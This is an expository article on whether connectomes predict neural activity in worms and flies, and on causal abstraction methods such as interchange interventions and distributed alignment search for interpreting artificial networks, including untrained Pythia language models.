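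Signals outside the synapses explain part of the gap. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that have trouble releasing peptides and similar chemicals, and the wiring-based predictions fitted these worms somewhat better. In normal worms, activating a neuron called RID caused strong responses in three types of neuron that, according to the wiring, should hardly have reacted. In the mutants these responses were weak or absent. The team found another 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only by such chemicals. The simulation's assumptions about timing and other properties of neurons may also explain some of the gap.

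The atlas has its own limits. The engineered worms were sluggish even when free to move, crawling at about a fifth of the normal speed or less. Responses often varied from one trial to the next, sometimes in sign. The team activated only one neuron at a time, so the atlas can't show effects that depend on combinations of neurons. Such effects mattered most in the small network that played Space Invaders. Still, a simulation based on the atlas was better than simulations based on wiring at predicting which neurons are active together in an undisturbed worm.

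The atlas can also suggest what a neuron does, but only with the help of earlier work. Earlier studies had associated the neuron AVJ with egg-laying and forward movement. In the atlas, activating AVJ made another neuron, AVD, respond. Other researchers had already linked AVD to backing away from a stimulus, so Randi and colleagues suggest that AVJ helps coordinate backward movement. The evidence linking AVD to backward movement comes from studies of moving worms.

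### Simulating the fly's brain

In 2024, a large consortium released the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain. *Disentangling how the brain is wired* (Sprecher, 2024) reports that it contains 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Nobody has stimulated all of these neurons one by one, so researchers have used simulations to explore what the wiring might do.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons with a very simple model. Each neuron has a voltage v, which rests at −52 millivolts, and an input g, which decays quickly:

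dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20 ms

dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

When v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. After a short delay, g in every neuron it connects to changes by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, upward if the firing neuron is excitatory and downward if it is inhibitory. Under these equations, a single spike must arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire, so neurons mostly fire when many inputs add up. Shiu and colleagues had to choose only one number freely, the 0.275 millivolts. The rest came from the connectome, predictions of which transmitter each neuron uses, and earlier work on flies.

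They tested the model on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube through which it eats, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the base of the tube. Activating the sugar-sensing neurons in the simulation made MN9 fire every time. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 simulations. The model also correctly predicted that ten cell types already known to respond to sugar would do so.

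Next they used light to activate 106 types of neuron in real flies and compared the results with the simulation.

| | Proboscis extended | Proboscis did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 types | 91 types |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but always predicting "no extension" would have been right about 92. Its more impressive result was finding 10 of the 14 types that did extend the proboscis, with only one false alarm. Of all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% were correct, or 84% excluding this screen.

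The simulation can't reproduce the effect of a cell type called Phantom, which extends the proboscis in real flies, perhaps by inhibiting a neuron that would otherwise hold back the response. Simulated neurons are silent until something excites them, so Phantom has no ongoing activity to reduce. The simulation also fails on a cell type called Usnea, which probably depends on peptides. Shiu and colleagues expect their model to do badly wherever such signals are important, and they cite the worm atlas as evidence.

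In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues modeled the part of the fly brain that detects motion. Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with connections taken from earlier maps. The maps left 734 numbers unknown, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds and how strong a single synapse is. The team set these by training the model to estimate motion in video clips, without using any recordings from flies.

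The team trained 50 versions of the model and compared the best ten with the results of 26 earlier studies. Together, these versions correctly predicted whether cells respond more to brightening or darkening for all 32 cell types where the answer was known, and identified the T4 and T5 cells as detectors of moving edges. When the team kept the wiring but chose the unknown numbers at random, the model still did well on brightening and darkening but poorly on direction. The wiring was therefore enough to predict responses to brightening and darkening, but predicting direction also required the assumption that this part of the brain detects motion.

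### How much activity to record

The 50 trained models had the same wiring and the same task, but they reached different solutions. In real flies, the cell type T4c responds to bright edges moving upward. In the models, T4c preferred upward motion in one group, downward motion in another, and no particular direction in a third. The upward group performed best, but its average error was only slightly lower than the downward group's (5.297 against 5.316). In the downward group, two cell types that inhibit T4c, Mi4 and Mi9, had swapped their preferences for brightening and darkening. An experimenter who measured only T4c in a real fly could therefore reject the wrong groups and infer the preferences of Mi4 and Mi9.

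Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, developed a general theory of how well a connectome determines a network's activity when the properties of individual neurons are unknown. They study a "student" network that has the same wiring as a "teacher" network and has to reproduce its activity. According to a summary of the work for the van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar (2024), the wiring is often not enough to determine the activity, even when the networks perform a specific task. But recordings from a small subset of neurons can remove the ambiguity, and researchers can use the theory to choose the most useful neurons to record.

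This is encouraging, since nobody can yet record every neuron in a behaving fly. But the result assumes that the student and the teacher are the same kind of network, whereas a real fly also has peptides and electrical connections that a model may omit. Lappalainen and colleagues found that sparse wiring also helps. In artificial networks trained to recognize handwritten digits, knowing only which neurons were connected gave much better predictions of activity when 10% of the possible connections existed (a typical correlation of 0.85) than when 80% did (0.38).

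Kyllmann and Keesey describe a more direct plan to measure the fly's "effectome", a model of how strongly each neuron affects the others. Researchers would stimulate neurons with light and use the connectome as a first estimate of where to expect effects. A finished effectome would be something like the worm atlas, but for a brain with several hundred times as many neurons. With these methods, researchers may soon predict what most neurons in a fly will do, but they would still have to work out what the activity represents.

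### Eight neurons and the escape circuit

Kyllmann and Keesey accept that a connectome is necessary but rarely sufficient for explaining a circuit, but they argue that it leads researchers to experiments nobody would otherwise have tried. For example, one team simulated the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, to look for neurons that could produce rhythmic leg movements. They identified DNb08, a neuron nobody had tested before. When they activated it in real flies, the flies' legs moved rhythmically, in a pattern different from walking.

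Another of their examples concerns the giant fibres, two large neurons that carry signals from the brain to the muscles for jumping and flight when a fly escapes. In *The Drosophila connectome reveals axo-axonic synapses on descending neurons*, Ceballos, Lopez and colleagues (2026) searched the connectome of a male fly's nerve cord and found 97 neurons with synapses directly on the giant fibres' axons, the long branches that carry their outgoing signals. Eight of these neurons made strong connections with the giant fibres but few with other neurons descending from the brain. The connectome data suggested that the eight use acetylcholine, which usually excites other neurons in the fly's nervous system, so the team predicted that they would make the giant fibres fire more easily.

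A simulation of the whole nerve cord supported this. The giant fibre fired more often when the octet was active, and the effect disappeared when the researchers deleted the octet from the simulation. They then tested the prediction in five flies by giving the giant fibres electrical pulses just too weak to work reliably. The jump and flight muscles responded to about 20% of the pulses, but to nearly all of them when light also activated the octet. Light had no such effect in flies without a working light-sensitive protein.

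The electrodes stimulated the giant fibres in the brain, but the octet contacts them only in the nerve cord. Ceballos and colleagues removed the heads of some flies and showed that the giant fibres can also start a signal in the nerve cord, so the octet could act on them there. The evidence is still limited because the light probably also activated a few neighbouring neurons, though these connect only weakly to the giant fibres, and because the wiring map came from a single fly.

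The researchers found the octet in the wiring, predicted its effect and then confirmed it, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks that connectomes produce only data. It is a weaker answer to Gomez-Marin, who grants that connectomes can be very useful for understanding simple motor patterns. They predicted that one group of neurons would excite another, which in his terms is a horizontal result. Ceballos and colleagues could connect this result to escape because other researchers had already discovered what the giant fibres do.

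### How far "sugar" and "escape" can reach

In all this work, the labels that give neural activity a meaning come from the sensory and motor ends of the nervous system. Shiu and colleagues could call some neurons "sugar neurons" because earlier experiments had shown which cells on the fly's mouthparts respond to sugar, and could call MN9's activity "feeding" because they knew which part of the proboscis it lifts. They chose the feeding circuit partly because its inputs and outputs were well known. Without these labels, someone running the same simulation would see activity spread from one set of numbered cells to another and would have no reason to connect it with food.

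The label "responds to sugar" is too broad to show what a neuron contributes. Strong activation of the sugar neurons made 455 neurons fire in the simulation. Shiu and colleagues looked closely at the 200 that responded most and found only 47 that could also activate MN9. Some of the others may belong to circuits for memory, egg-laying or searching for food, which sugar also affects.

The label "sugar" can also be too narrow. When Shiu and colleagues activated the sugar and water neurons just enough to produce the same response in MN9, the sugar pathway involved 377 neurons and the water pathway 391, with 250 in common. The shared neurons can't represent sugar specifically. They might represent something worth swallowing, or they might just be steps towards extending the proboscis. The label isn't quite accurate even for the first neurons in the sugar pathway, because silencing them in real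 flies made the flies less likely to extend the proboscis to plain water.

Labels from the motor end have the opposite problem. *Taste quality and hunger interactions in a feeding sensorimotor circuit* traces the route from taste to movement through only three or four synapses, and finds that activating any of the neurons along it extends the proboscis. Every neuron on the route could therefore be labeled "extend the proboscis". Many of them also respond to sugar, so neurons in the middle of the route could have either label. To choose between the labels, an experimenter would have to separate the taste from the movement, for instance by giving sugar to a fly that has eaten enough. A neuron that kept responding while the proboscis stayed in would be a better candidate for "sugar". But hunger also changes how the sugar-sensing neurons respond, so the test might be inconclusive.

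Researchers sometimes know how a neuron affects behaviour but are unsure what it detects. Taste neurons called Ir94e respond to low levels of salt and to male genitals, among other things, and earlier work had suggested that they attract flies to salt. Shiu and colleagues' simulation predicted that they would instead discourage feeding. In real flies, activating them made the flies less likely to extend the proboscis to weak sugar water, though they still responded to strong sugar water. This changed the neurons' label from attractive to aversive, at least for feeding, but it didn't settle whether their activity represents salt, another fly, or something else that goes with both.

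The octet is in a similar position. Its name, AN08B098, places it in a family of neurons called 8B. *A library of lineage-specific driver lines connects developing neuronal circuits to behavior* reports that activating 8B neurons makes flies take off, and that some both send signals to the giant fibres and receive signals from them. 8B neurons also receive information about leg position. The octet's activity could therefore mean that there is danger, that the legs are in position for a jump, or that the giant fibres have just fired. All three would be consistent with the octet making escape more likely. Researchers could test these possibilities by recording from the octet when a fly sees a threat, and varying the position of the fly's legs. This would tell them more than activating the octet again.

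Researchers can infer more about a neuron when they can trace its connections to labelled cells on both the input and output sides. Kyllmann and Keesey describe a visual neuron called LT52, which researchers first identified in the connectome. It receives signals from the front legs through a path of three synapses, and also from cells that detect moving objects. Its connections suggest that it inhibits those same object-detecting cells and the neurons that steer the fly towards what they detect. Its discoverers therefore propose that LT52 stops a grooming fly from turning towards its own leg. In recordings, LT52 responded more to the fly's own movements than to objects on a screen, which fits the proposal, but researchers have not yet done the interventions that would test it decisively.

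If the proposal is right, LT52 might signal "that moving thing is my leg", or it might signal only that the legs are moving, whether or not the fly can see them. An experimenter could test this by comparing LT52's responses during grooming in the light and in the dark. If it responded equally in both, "my legs are moving" would be the better description, even though LT52's effect on steering would be useful only in the light.

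## A same-or-different network: testing a higher-level description

In the fly, researchers could name the neurons close to the senses and the muscles, but they were often unsure what to call the ones in between. The same problem arises in an artificial network of thirteen units that Geiger, Harding and Icard describe. Its designers chose every connection, and anyone can work out the effect of any intervention by hand, but it is still an open question what the units in the middle represent.

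The network's task comes from a psychological test that David Premack described in 1983. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is "yes" for two identical diamonds and two identical faces. It is also "yes" for two different shapes and two different faces, because the objects differ within each pair. It is "no" for two different shapes and two identical faces. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, while pigeons and other primates have not shown that they can. Two-year-old children manage it only with some symbolic help. Some researchers concluded that the task requires symbols and rules, and that neural networks would never generalize on it properly. If a network does succeed, we can ask whether it works out "same" or "different" for each pair, as a person might.

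The obvious method needs three comparisons. Let A1 to A4 be the four objects, each coded as 0 or 1:

B1 = 1 if A1 = A2, and 0 otherwise

B2 = 1 if A3 = A4, and 0 otherwise

C = 1 if B1 = B2, and 0 otherwise

All three rules describe the same logic gate, XNOR, which outputs 1 when its two inputs match. In this circuit, B1 seems to mean "the first pair is the same" and B2 "the second pair is the same". But the circuit is only a hypothesis about the network, which contains no gates, just units that add, subtract and multiply.

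### When two causal models describe one system

The network and the circuit are both causal models, like the equations for the thermostat. To compare them, a researcher needs an alignment map, which says which states of the network count as which values of B1, B2 and the other variables in the circuit. The circuit is a causal abstraction of the network if

τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i))

Here L is the low-level model (the network), H is the high-level model (the circuit), i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the circuit, and τ is the alignment map. The equation compares the results of two procedures. The researcher can either intervene on the network, run it and translate the result into the circuit's terms, or translate the intervention first and then run the circuit. If both procedures always end in the same state, the circuit correctly predicts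 the effect of every matching intervention on the network.

This idea predates its use on neural networks. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) asked when two causal models with different amounts of detail can describe the same system. Temperature and pressure give a good causal description of a gas, although a litre of it contains some 10²² molecules. Total cholesterol is a bad high-level variable. Doctors once thought that it determined the risk of heart disease, but raising it increased the risk in some trials and lowered it in others. The total is the sum of LDL cholesterol, which is harmful, and HDL cholesterol, which is protective, so two diets can raise it by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart. "Raise total cholesterol" therefore doesn't specify one intervention, and no rule that relates heart disease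 to the total alone can match what happens in the body.

Rubenstein and colleagues called a high-level model that passes their test an "exact transformation" of the low-level one. Besides the equation above, they required every high-level intervention to match at least one low-level intervention, and the matching to preserve the order of interventions. For example, if one intervention removes a light bulb and another removes both that bulb and a second one, the high-level counterpart of the larger intervention must include the counterpart of the smaller.

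Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, showed that this test is too easy to pass. Suppose X2 copies X1 in one model, and the two variables are unrelated in another. The first model allows only interventions that set X1, and the second allows only interventions that set both variables to the same value. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other, although X1 causes X2 only in the first. This can happen because the test allows interventions to be paired freely. Beckers and Halpern therefore required the alignment map to determine which interventions match. They also defined stricter kinds of abstraction, and expected the strictest, constructive abstraction, to be the most useful in practice. It requires each high-level variable to have its own cluster of low-level variables, with no overlap between clusters.

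Their example is an election with 99 voters in three groups of 33. The high-level model contains only each group's vote total and the winner. Fixing all 33 votes in a group has a high-level counterpart because it fixes that group's total, but fixing one person's vote has no counterpart because it doesn't determine the total. Theorists are still revising these definitions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of abstractions that meet every requirement except the one about separate clusters, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) restates most of the definitions without assuming any particular kind of causal model.

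### Thirteen units worked by hand

The thirteen-unit network has four inputs (X1 to X4), two rows of four hidden units (call them H1 to H4 and K1 to K4) and one output, Y. Every unit outside the input row adds up weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero. Written out, the first hidden row is

H1 = max(0, X1 − X2)  H2 = max(0, X2 − X1)

H3 = max(0, X3 − X4)  H4 = max(0, X4 − X3)

The second hidden row is

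K1 = max(0, H1 + H2 − H3 − H4)  K2 = max(0, H3 + H4 − H1 − H2)

K3 = H1 + H2  K4 = H3 + H4

and the output is

Y = max(0, K1 + K2 − 0.99 K3 − 0.99 K4)

Geiger, Harding and Icard align this network with the circuit as follows. Each input X corresponds to the A with the same number. B1 is 1 if H1 and H2 are equal, and B2 is 1 if H3 and H4 are equal. C is 1 if Y is zero. The K units correspond to nothing in the circuit.

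In the input (1, 0, 1, 0), both pairs differ, so the right answer is "yes". To test the alignment, a researcher runs the network on another input that begins (1, 1), copies the values of H1 and H2, and pastes them in while the network processes (1, 0, 1, 0). According to the circuit, the answer should flip, because changing B1 from 0 to 1 while B2 stays at 0 changes C from 1 to 0.

| | Before the swap | After the swap |
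|---|---|---|
| H1, H2 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 (pasted in) |
| H3, H4 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| K1, K2 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| K3, K4 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Y | max(0, −1.98) = 0 | max(0, 1 − 0.99) = 0.01 |
| Network's answer | yes | no |
| Circuit's B1, B2, C | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |

The network always does what the circuit predicts when the inputs are 0s and 1s. The second row of hidden units uses only the sums H1 + H2 and H3 + H4, and each sum is 0 when the two inputs in its pair match and 1 when they differ. In the four possible cases, Y is 0 when the sums are equal and 0.01 when they aren't.

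A lesion would have given a much more confusing result. If a researcher fixes H1 and H2 at zero to remove their contribution, the rest of the network behaves as if the first pair were always the same, because both units are zero when that pair is the same. The network then gets 8 of the 16 possible inputs wrong, all of them inputs where the first pair differs. Someone who saw only these results might well conclude that H1 and H2 detect difference and have no role when the objects match.

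If both units are fixed at 1, they are equal, so the alignment map as stated counts the first pair as the same. If the second pair differs, the circuit then predicts "no", but Y comes out as zero and the network answers "yes". This isn't a real failure of the circuit, because no input can switch on both units, which would require X1 to be both larger and smaller than X2. The definition avoids such cases by letting the alignment map leave some states untranslated. Interchange interventions avoid them too, since they only paste in values that the units take when the network runs on an actual input.

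The units also carry information that the circuit leaves out. H1 is on when the first object has the larger number, and H2 when the second does. The rest of the network uses only their sum, so it treats the two cases the same way. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, show that every alignment of this kind breaks down into three steps: dropping some variables (here the K units), merging others (H1 with H2, and H3 with H4), and merging values (here "first is larger" and "second is larger" both become "different"). They built a bigger network for the same task, with three possible shapes instead of two numbers. It has 81 possible inputs, so there are 6,561 ways to choose a base input and a source for one swap, and 531,441 ways to choose a base input and two sources for two swaps at once. They checked all of these cases in code, and the network and the circuit agree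 in every one.

### Why a trained network needs new coordinates

In a trained network, unlike one built by hand, a researcher can't expect each high-level variable to have its own units. Beckers and Halpern give a simple example of overlapping clusters. An object's kinetic energy depends on its mass and speed, and its potential energy on its mass and height. Because mass contributes to both energies, the three low-level variables don't divide into a separate cluster for each. Like mass, units in trained networks often contribute to several high-level variables.

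For networks, a change of coordinates can often solve the problem. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes AND. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden units that hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

h1 = 0.94 x1 − 0.34 x2

h2 = 0.34 x1 + 0.94 x2

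The network answers "true" if h1 + h2 − 1.8 is above zero, which happens only when both inputs are 1.

Suppose a researcher guesses that h1 stands for the first input and h2 for the second. On the input (0, 1), h1 is −0.34 and h2 is 0.94, and the answer is "false". On (1, 1), h1 is 0.60. If the guess is right, pasting this value into the run on (0, 1) should change the first input from 0 to 1 and make the answer "true". But 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 is −0.26, so the answer is still "false". The network does have a variable for its first input, but it is the combination 0.94 h1 + 0.34 h2, which always equals x1. If the researcher changes this combination from 0 to 1 and keeps the perpendicular combination fixed, h1 becomes 0.60 and h2 becomes 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, just above 1.8, so the answer is "true".

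A person can find the right angle by trial and error with two units, but sixteen or more require a systematic search. Geiger, Wu and colleagues invented distributed alignment search to do this.

1. The researcher trains a network on the task and then freezes its weights.
2. The researcher proposes a high-level model, picks a layer of the network, and decides how many directions in that layer each high-level variable gets. The directions that belong to one variable form a subspace, which may cut across every unit in the layer.
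3. The high-level model produces the training examples. Each one has a base input, one or more source inputs, and the output that the high-level model gives when some of its variables take their values from the sources.
4. A computer program starts with an arbitrary rotation of the layer. It rotates the activations for the base and the source, replaces the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotates the result back and lets the network finish its computation.
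5. The program compares the network's output with the predicted one and adjusts the rotation slightly to bring them closer. It repeats this many times, changing only the rotation and never the network.

For a single source, the edited activations in step 4 are

h′ = R⁻¹(P₀ R h_base + P₁ R h_source)

where R is the rotation, P₁ keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the rest to zero, and P₀ does the opposite.

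The score is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = (swaps after which the network gives the predicted output) ÷ (all swaps tried)

An IIA of 1 means the high-level model correctly predicted the result of every swap. On a yes-or-no task with balanced answers, a high-level model with no connection to the network would score about 0.5. In the original method, the researcher has to find the right number of directions by trying several. A later version, described in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the number along with the rotation.

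### What the search found

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a three-layer network on the same-or-different task, representing each object by a random list of numbers. The network answered correctly for all the test lists, none of which were in its training data. They then compared three high-level models that all solve the task perfectly. One computes whether the objects in each pair are the same, like the three-gate circuit. Another computes this for the first pair only, and the third stores only the identity of the first object. The last two compute the rest in a single final step. The table gives the best IIA for each model in the network's first layer.

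| Variables in the high-level model | Learned rotation | Search through groups of units | Units closest to the learned rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sameness of both pairs | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Sameness of the first pair | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The network evidently computes the sameness of each pair, as the circuit does, but spreads the results over many units. The high score in the middle row is consistent with the circuit, because a network that contains both sameness variables also contains the first. By the second layer, the best score for both pairs had fallen to 0.67, presumably because the network had begun to combine the two results into its answer.

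The search tried only runs of neighbouring units and missed the grouping in the last column. That grouping scored 0.73, which is still far below 1. A full search was impractical because there are about 600 million ways to pick 16 units out of 32.

Even with a perfect IIA for sameness, the subspace might only store both objects of a pair, and the network might compare them later. Swapping in two stored objects would also swap in the relation between them, so the IIA would be just as high. To test this, Geiger, Wu and colleagues learned another rotation inside the subspace for the first pair's sameness, looking for directions that hold the first object's identity. The best score was 0.51, no better than chance. They conclude that the network encodes an abstract relation, separate from the objects it relates.

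A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, since a better search might have succeeded, but this failure is more convincing because the same test found hidden contents in another network. The team trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a car" follows from the same sentence with "taxi" in place of "car". In the ninth of BERT's twelve layers, 256 directions seemed to record whether one word entails the other, with an IIA of 1.00. But when the team searched this subspace for the identity of a word, the score was 0.97 or 0.98. The subspace held both words, so the label "this word entails that one" was wrong, or at least misleading, despite its perfect score.

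The team also tried the method on untrained networks, which perform at chance on the task. When the hidden layer was small, no rotation could make such a network behave like the circuit. When it was far larger than the input, the IIA rose because the search had many random connections to choose from. A high IIA is therefore weaker evidence for the circuit when the hidden layer is very large.

The method can only test descriptions that somebody has already thought of. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, point out that the method works for tasks people have mastered, such as adding two-digit numbers, but not for a network that predicts how proteins fold. They prove that a high-level model can be learned directly from low-level measurements under certain assumptions, chiefly that a small number of factors carry all the influence between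 low-level variables. This would give researchers the factors and their causal connections, but they would still have to work out what each factor stands for.

### A circuit that never compares the second pair

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe another circuit for the task, which makes it much harder to say what represents what. It has the same inputs as before and the following rules:

D1 = 1 if A1 = A2, and 0 otherwise

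D2 = 1 if both pairs show the same relation, and 0 otherwise

C = D2

D2 takes in all four objects and computes the final answer in one step, and C just copies it. No variable in this circuit says whether the second pair is the same. Yet anyone who knows D1 and D2 can work it out:

| D1 | D2 | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | same | same |
| 1 | 0 | same | different |
| 0 | 1 | different | different |
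| 0 | 0 | different | same |

The second pair is the same exactly when D1 and D2 are equal. So a researcher can recode the two variables by setting B1 = D1, and B2 = 1 if D1 = D2 and 0 otherwise. This loses no information, because D1 and D2 can be recovered from B1 and B2. After the recoding, the circuit has the same rules as the three-gate circuit.

Interventions also match, but they are more complicated here. In the three-gate circuit, an experimenter can make the first pair count as different by holding B1 at 0. Doing the same here requires holding D1 at 0 and giving D2 a new rule, "1 if A3 and A4 differ". Making the second pair count as the same requires forcing D2 to copy D1. These operations have all the right effects, and the experimenter can do them in any order without one disturbing the other, just like interventions on separate parts.

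Geiger, Harding and Icard say that, in a sense, this circuit represents the sameness of the second pair. They are inclined to accept that it implements the three-gate circuit, because the recoding gives an experimenter complete control over the behaviour in terms of "same" and "different". In that case, no particular state of a particular part does the representing. They suggest thinking of representation in terms of the operations that put the circuit into the state of representing something. They also admit that many people will feel strongly that the circuit doesn't represent sameness, and that a child who solved the task this way would not be thinking about whether two faces match. In their view, this feeling is really about what makes a good explanation, since a description can be true of a system without explaining much.

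A more direct reason to doubt that the circuit represents the second pair's sameness is that D1 has no effect on anything. Lesioning D1 or swapping its value never changes the answer, and no part of the circuit compares D1 with D2. Only the recoding compares them, and its rule, "1 if D1 = D2", is itself an XNOR gate that the researcher has added from outside. In Harding's terms, D1 and D2 together carry the information that the second pair is the same, but the circuit doesn't use it in that form.

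Looking inside D2 might change the verdict. Its four-input rule could be a table of sixteen answers, in which case there is nothing more to find. Or D2 could contain three XNOR gates, one of which compares the second pair, and an ordinary swap would reveal it. The causal model can't distinguish these possibilities because it treats D2 as a single part.

A researcher could also rule out the recoding by restricting which alignment maps are allowed. No rotation of D1 and D2 produces a variable that behaves like B2, so distributed alignment search would reject the recoding. A rotation only mixes values in fixed proportions, much as later units in a network do when they add up their inputs, which is some reason to think that a network could itself use what a rotation finds. Researchers disagree about whether to allow other maps as well, but with no restriction at all the test becomes far too easy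 to pass.

### How the middle of a network might inherit its content

Geiger, Harding and Icard propose that if the three-gate circuit is the right description of a network, the network's units inherit their content from the variables they realize. The argument starts by taking the circuit's inputs A3 and A4 to stand for the expressions on two faces, and its output C to stand for the answer. B2 is 1 whenever the expressions match, and the circuit needs this to be right to answer correctly, so B2 represents that the two faces have the same expression. In the thirteen-unit network, H3 and H4 together play the role of B2, so together they represent the same thing.

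This account is attractive because it turns a vague question about meaning into one that experiments can help answer. It gives H3 and H4 together a content that neither has alone. It also explains why an interchange intervention is better evidence than a lesion. A lesion may show that H3 and H4 matter, but a full set of swaps shows that they have the role that "these two are the same" has in the circuit.

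The account assumes, however, that the inputs and outputs already mean something. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge this and set aside the "thorny" question of how they get their meaning. In practice, researchers get these meanings from how they use the network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues note that the alignment is known in advance for the inputs and outputs, because people chose how to encode the objects and read the answer, and that only the alignment for the middle of the network has to be discovered. If someone instead used the four inputs for the votes of four judges, the same units would represent that the last two judges agree, even though the network's weights and the result of every swap would be the same as before.

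So the meanings that causal abstraction assigns to the middle of a system come from those already assigned to its inputs and outputs. This matters less for an artificial network with a known encoding than for the fly, where any error in a label such as "responds to sugar" would affect the interpretation of everything in the middle.

### Mistakes and the need for an imperfect fit

If the circuit fits the network perfectly, ordinary inputs never put H3 and H4 in the wrong state. The network can misrepresent something without an experimenter's interference only if it sometimes departs from the circuit and the circuit is still the right description of it.

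The thirteen-unit network does this if it receives numbers other than 0 and 1. For the input (1, 0, 200, 0), the two numbers differ in each pair, so the answer should be "yes". H1 is 1 and H3 is 200, which makes K2 equal to 199, K3 equal to 1 and K4 equal to 200. Y is therefore 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, and the network outputs "no". The network may seem to have misclassified the first pair as matching because its difference is tiny next to that of the second pair.

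Under another description, the network makes no mistake. If a pair's gap is the difference between its two numbers, the equations for the thirteen units imply that the network answers "yes" exactly when the larger gap is at most 199 times the smaller one. This holds for every possible input, including (1, 0, 200, 0). On inputs of 0 and 1 the rule always agrees with the three-gate circuit, so no swap between such inputs could provide evidence for one over the other. But the rule's middle variables are the sizes of the two gaps, and neither of them means "same" or "different". If this is the right description, H1 and H2 represent how far apart two numbers are, and they do so correctly even on (1, 0, 200, 0).

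Measuring the fit doesn't settle whether the network follows the three-gate circuit, because the result depends on the measure. If the inputs can be any whole numbers from 0 to 200, the circuit and the network give different answers on only about one input in a million, so an average such as IIA would be almost exactly 1. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) instead measures the fit by the largest discrepancy, so one wrong answer counts as much as a million. Someone who uses the average will tend to say that the network follows the circuit and makes a rare mistake, while someone who uses the largest discrepancy will tend to say that it follows another rule.

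We have reason to call a failure of the hand-built network a mistake, because its designers meant it to follow the circuit. Nobody designed the trained network's weights, but its training might play a similar role. During training, an answer counted as wrong whenever it disagreed with the same-or-different rule, however large or small the differences between objects were, so a later failure of this kind would be an error by the standard that shaped the network. Swapping activations can't show whether that standard also determines what the units represent, because that is a question about function and history. New inputs can at least separate the two descriptions. Inputs of 0 and 1 can never distinguish "the same" from "a gap of zero", but a single pair of numbers that are 200 apart is enough to show which rule the network follows.

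## Untrained language models that pass the alignment test

The same-or-different network could already do its task before anyone searched it for a circuit. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of search on language models that can't do the task they're tested on. They used Pythia, a family of models whose makers published copies from many stages of training, including the start, when all the weights are still random.

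The task is to work out who receives an object. One prompt introduces two friends, Juana and Kristi, who find a mango, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the right continuation is "Juana". The high-level model has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Here the order is ABBA (Juana, Kristi, Kristi, Juana), so the answer is the first name. If Juana had given the mango away, the order would have been ABAB and the answer would have been the second name.

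To test this description, Sutter and colleagues searched the middle layer of each Pythia model. Besides rotations, they tried a more flexible alignment map, a small neural network that can bend and stretch the activations in complicated ways as long as every step is reversible.

With this map, untrained models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million weights, reached an IIA of almost exactly 1. The two smallest can't do the task even after full training. Many researchers would take such a score as proof that a model keeps track of the order of the names. For example, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) states that "high IIA means the causal hypothesis is faithfully implemented". That paper uses only rotations, though, which did not reach such scores on the untrained models.

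### Five assumptions about the network

Sutter and colleagues also proved that if alignment maps only have to be reversible, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions.

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an endless one. This holds for text and for digital images.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
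3. In every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answers on the task.

None of these conditions concerns how the network gets from input to output. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, language models of the usual design almost certainly meet the second condition when their weights are random. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network without finding two that produced the same activations. The third condition can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, though it seems to hold in practice.

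### Building a map to fit the algorithm

The idea of the proof is easiest to see in a single layer. Each prompt puts the layer into a different state, so the map can give each prompt a code number and write that number into every coordinate. Suppose the Juana and Kristi prompt is number 17 and some other prompt with the order ABAB is number 42. Their translated states are (17, 17) and (42, 42). The first coordinate is supposed to stand for the order of the names, and the second for everything else.

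A researcher copies the first coordinate of prompt 42 into prompt 17, which gives (42, 17). No prompt produces this state by itself, so the map's builder can choose which activations the map translates it back into. Prompt 42 has the order ABAB, and the names in prompt 17 are Juana and Kristi, so the algorithm's answer is "Kristi". By the third assumption, some activations make the network output "Kristi". Tiny changes to them don't change the output, so there are infinitely many. The builder picks an unused one, assigns it to (42, 17), and does the same for every other mixed state.

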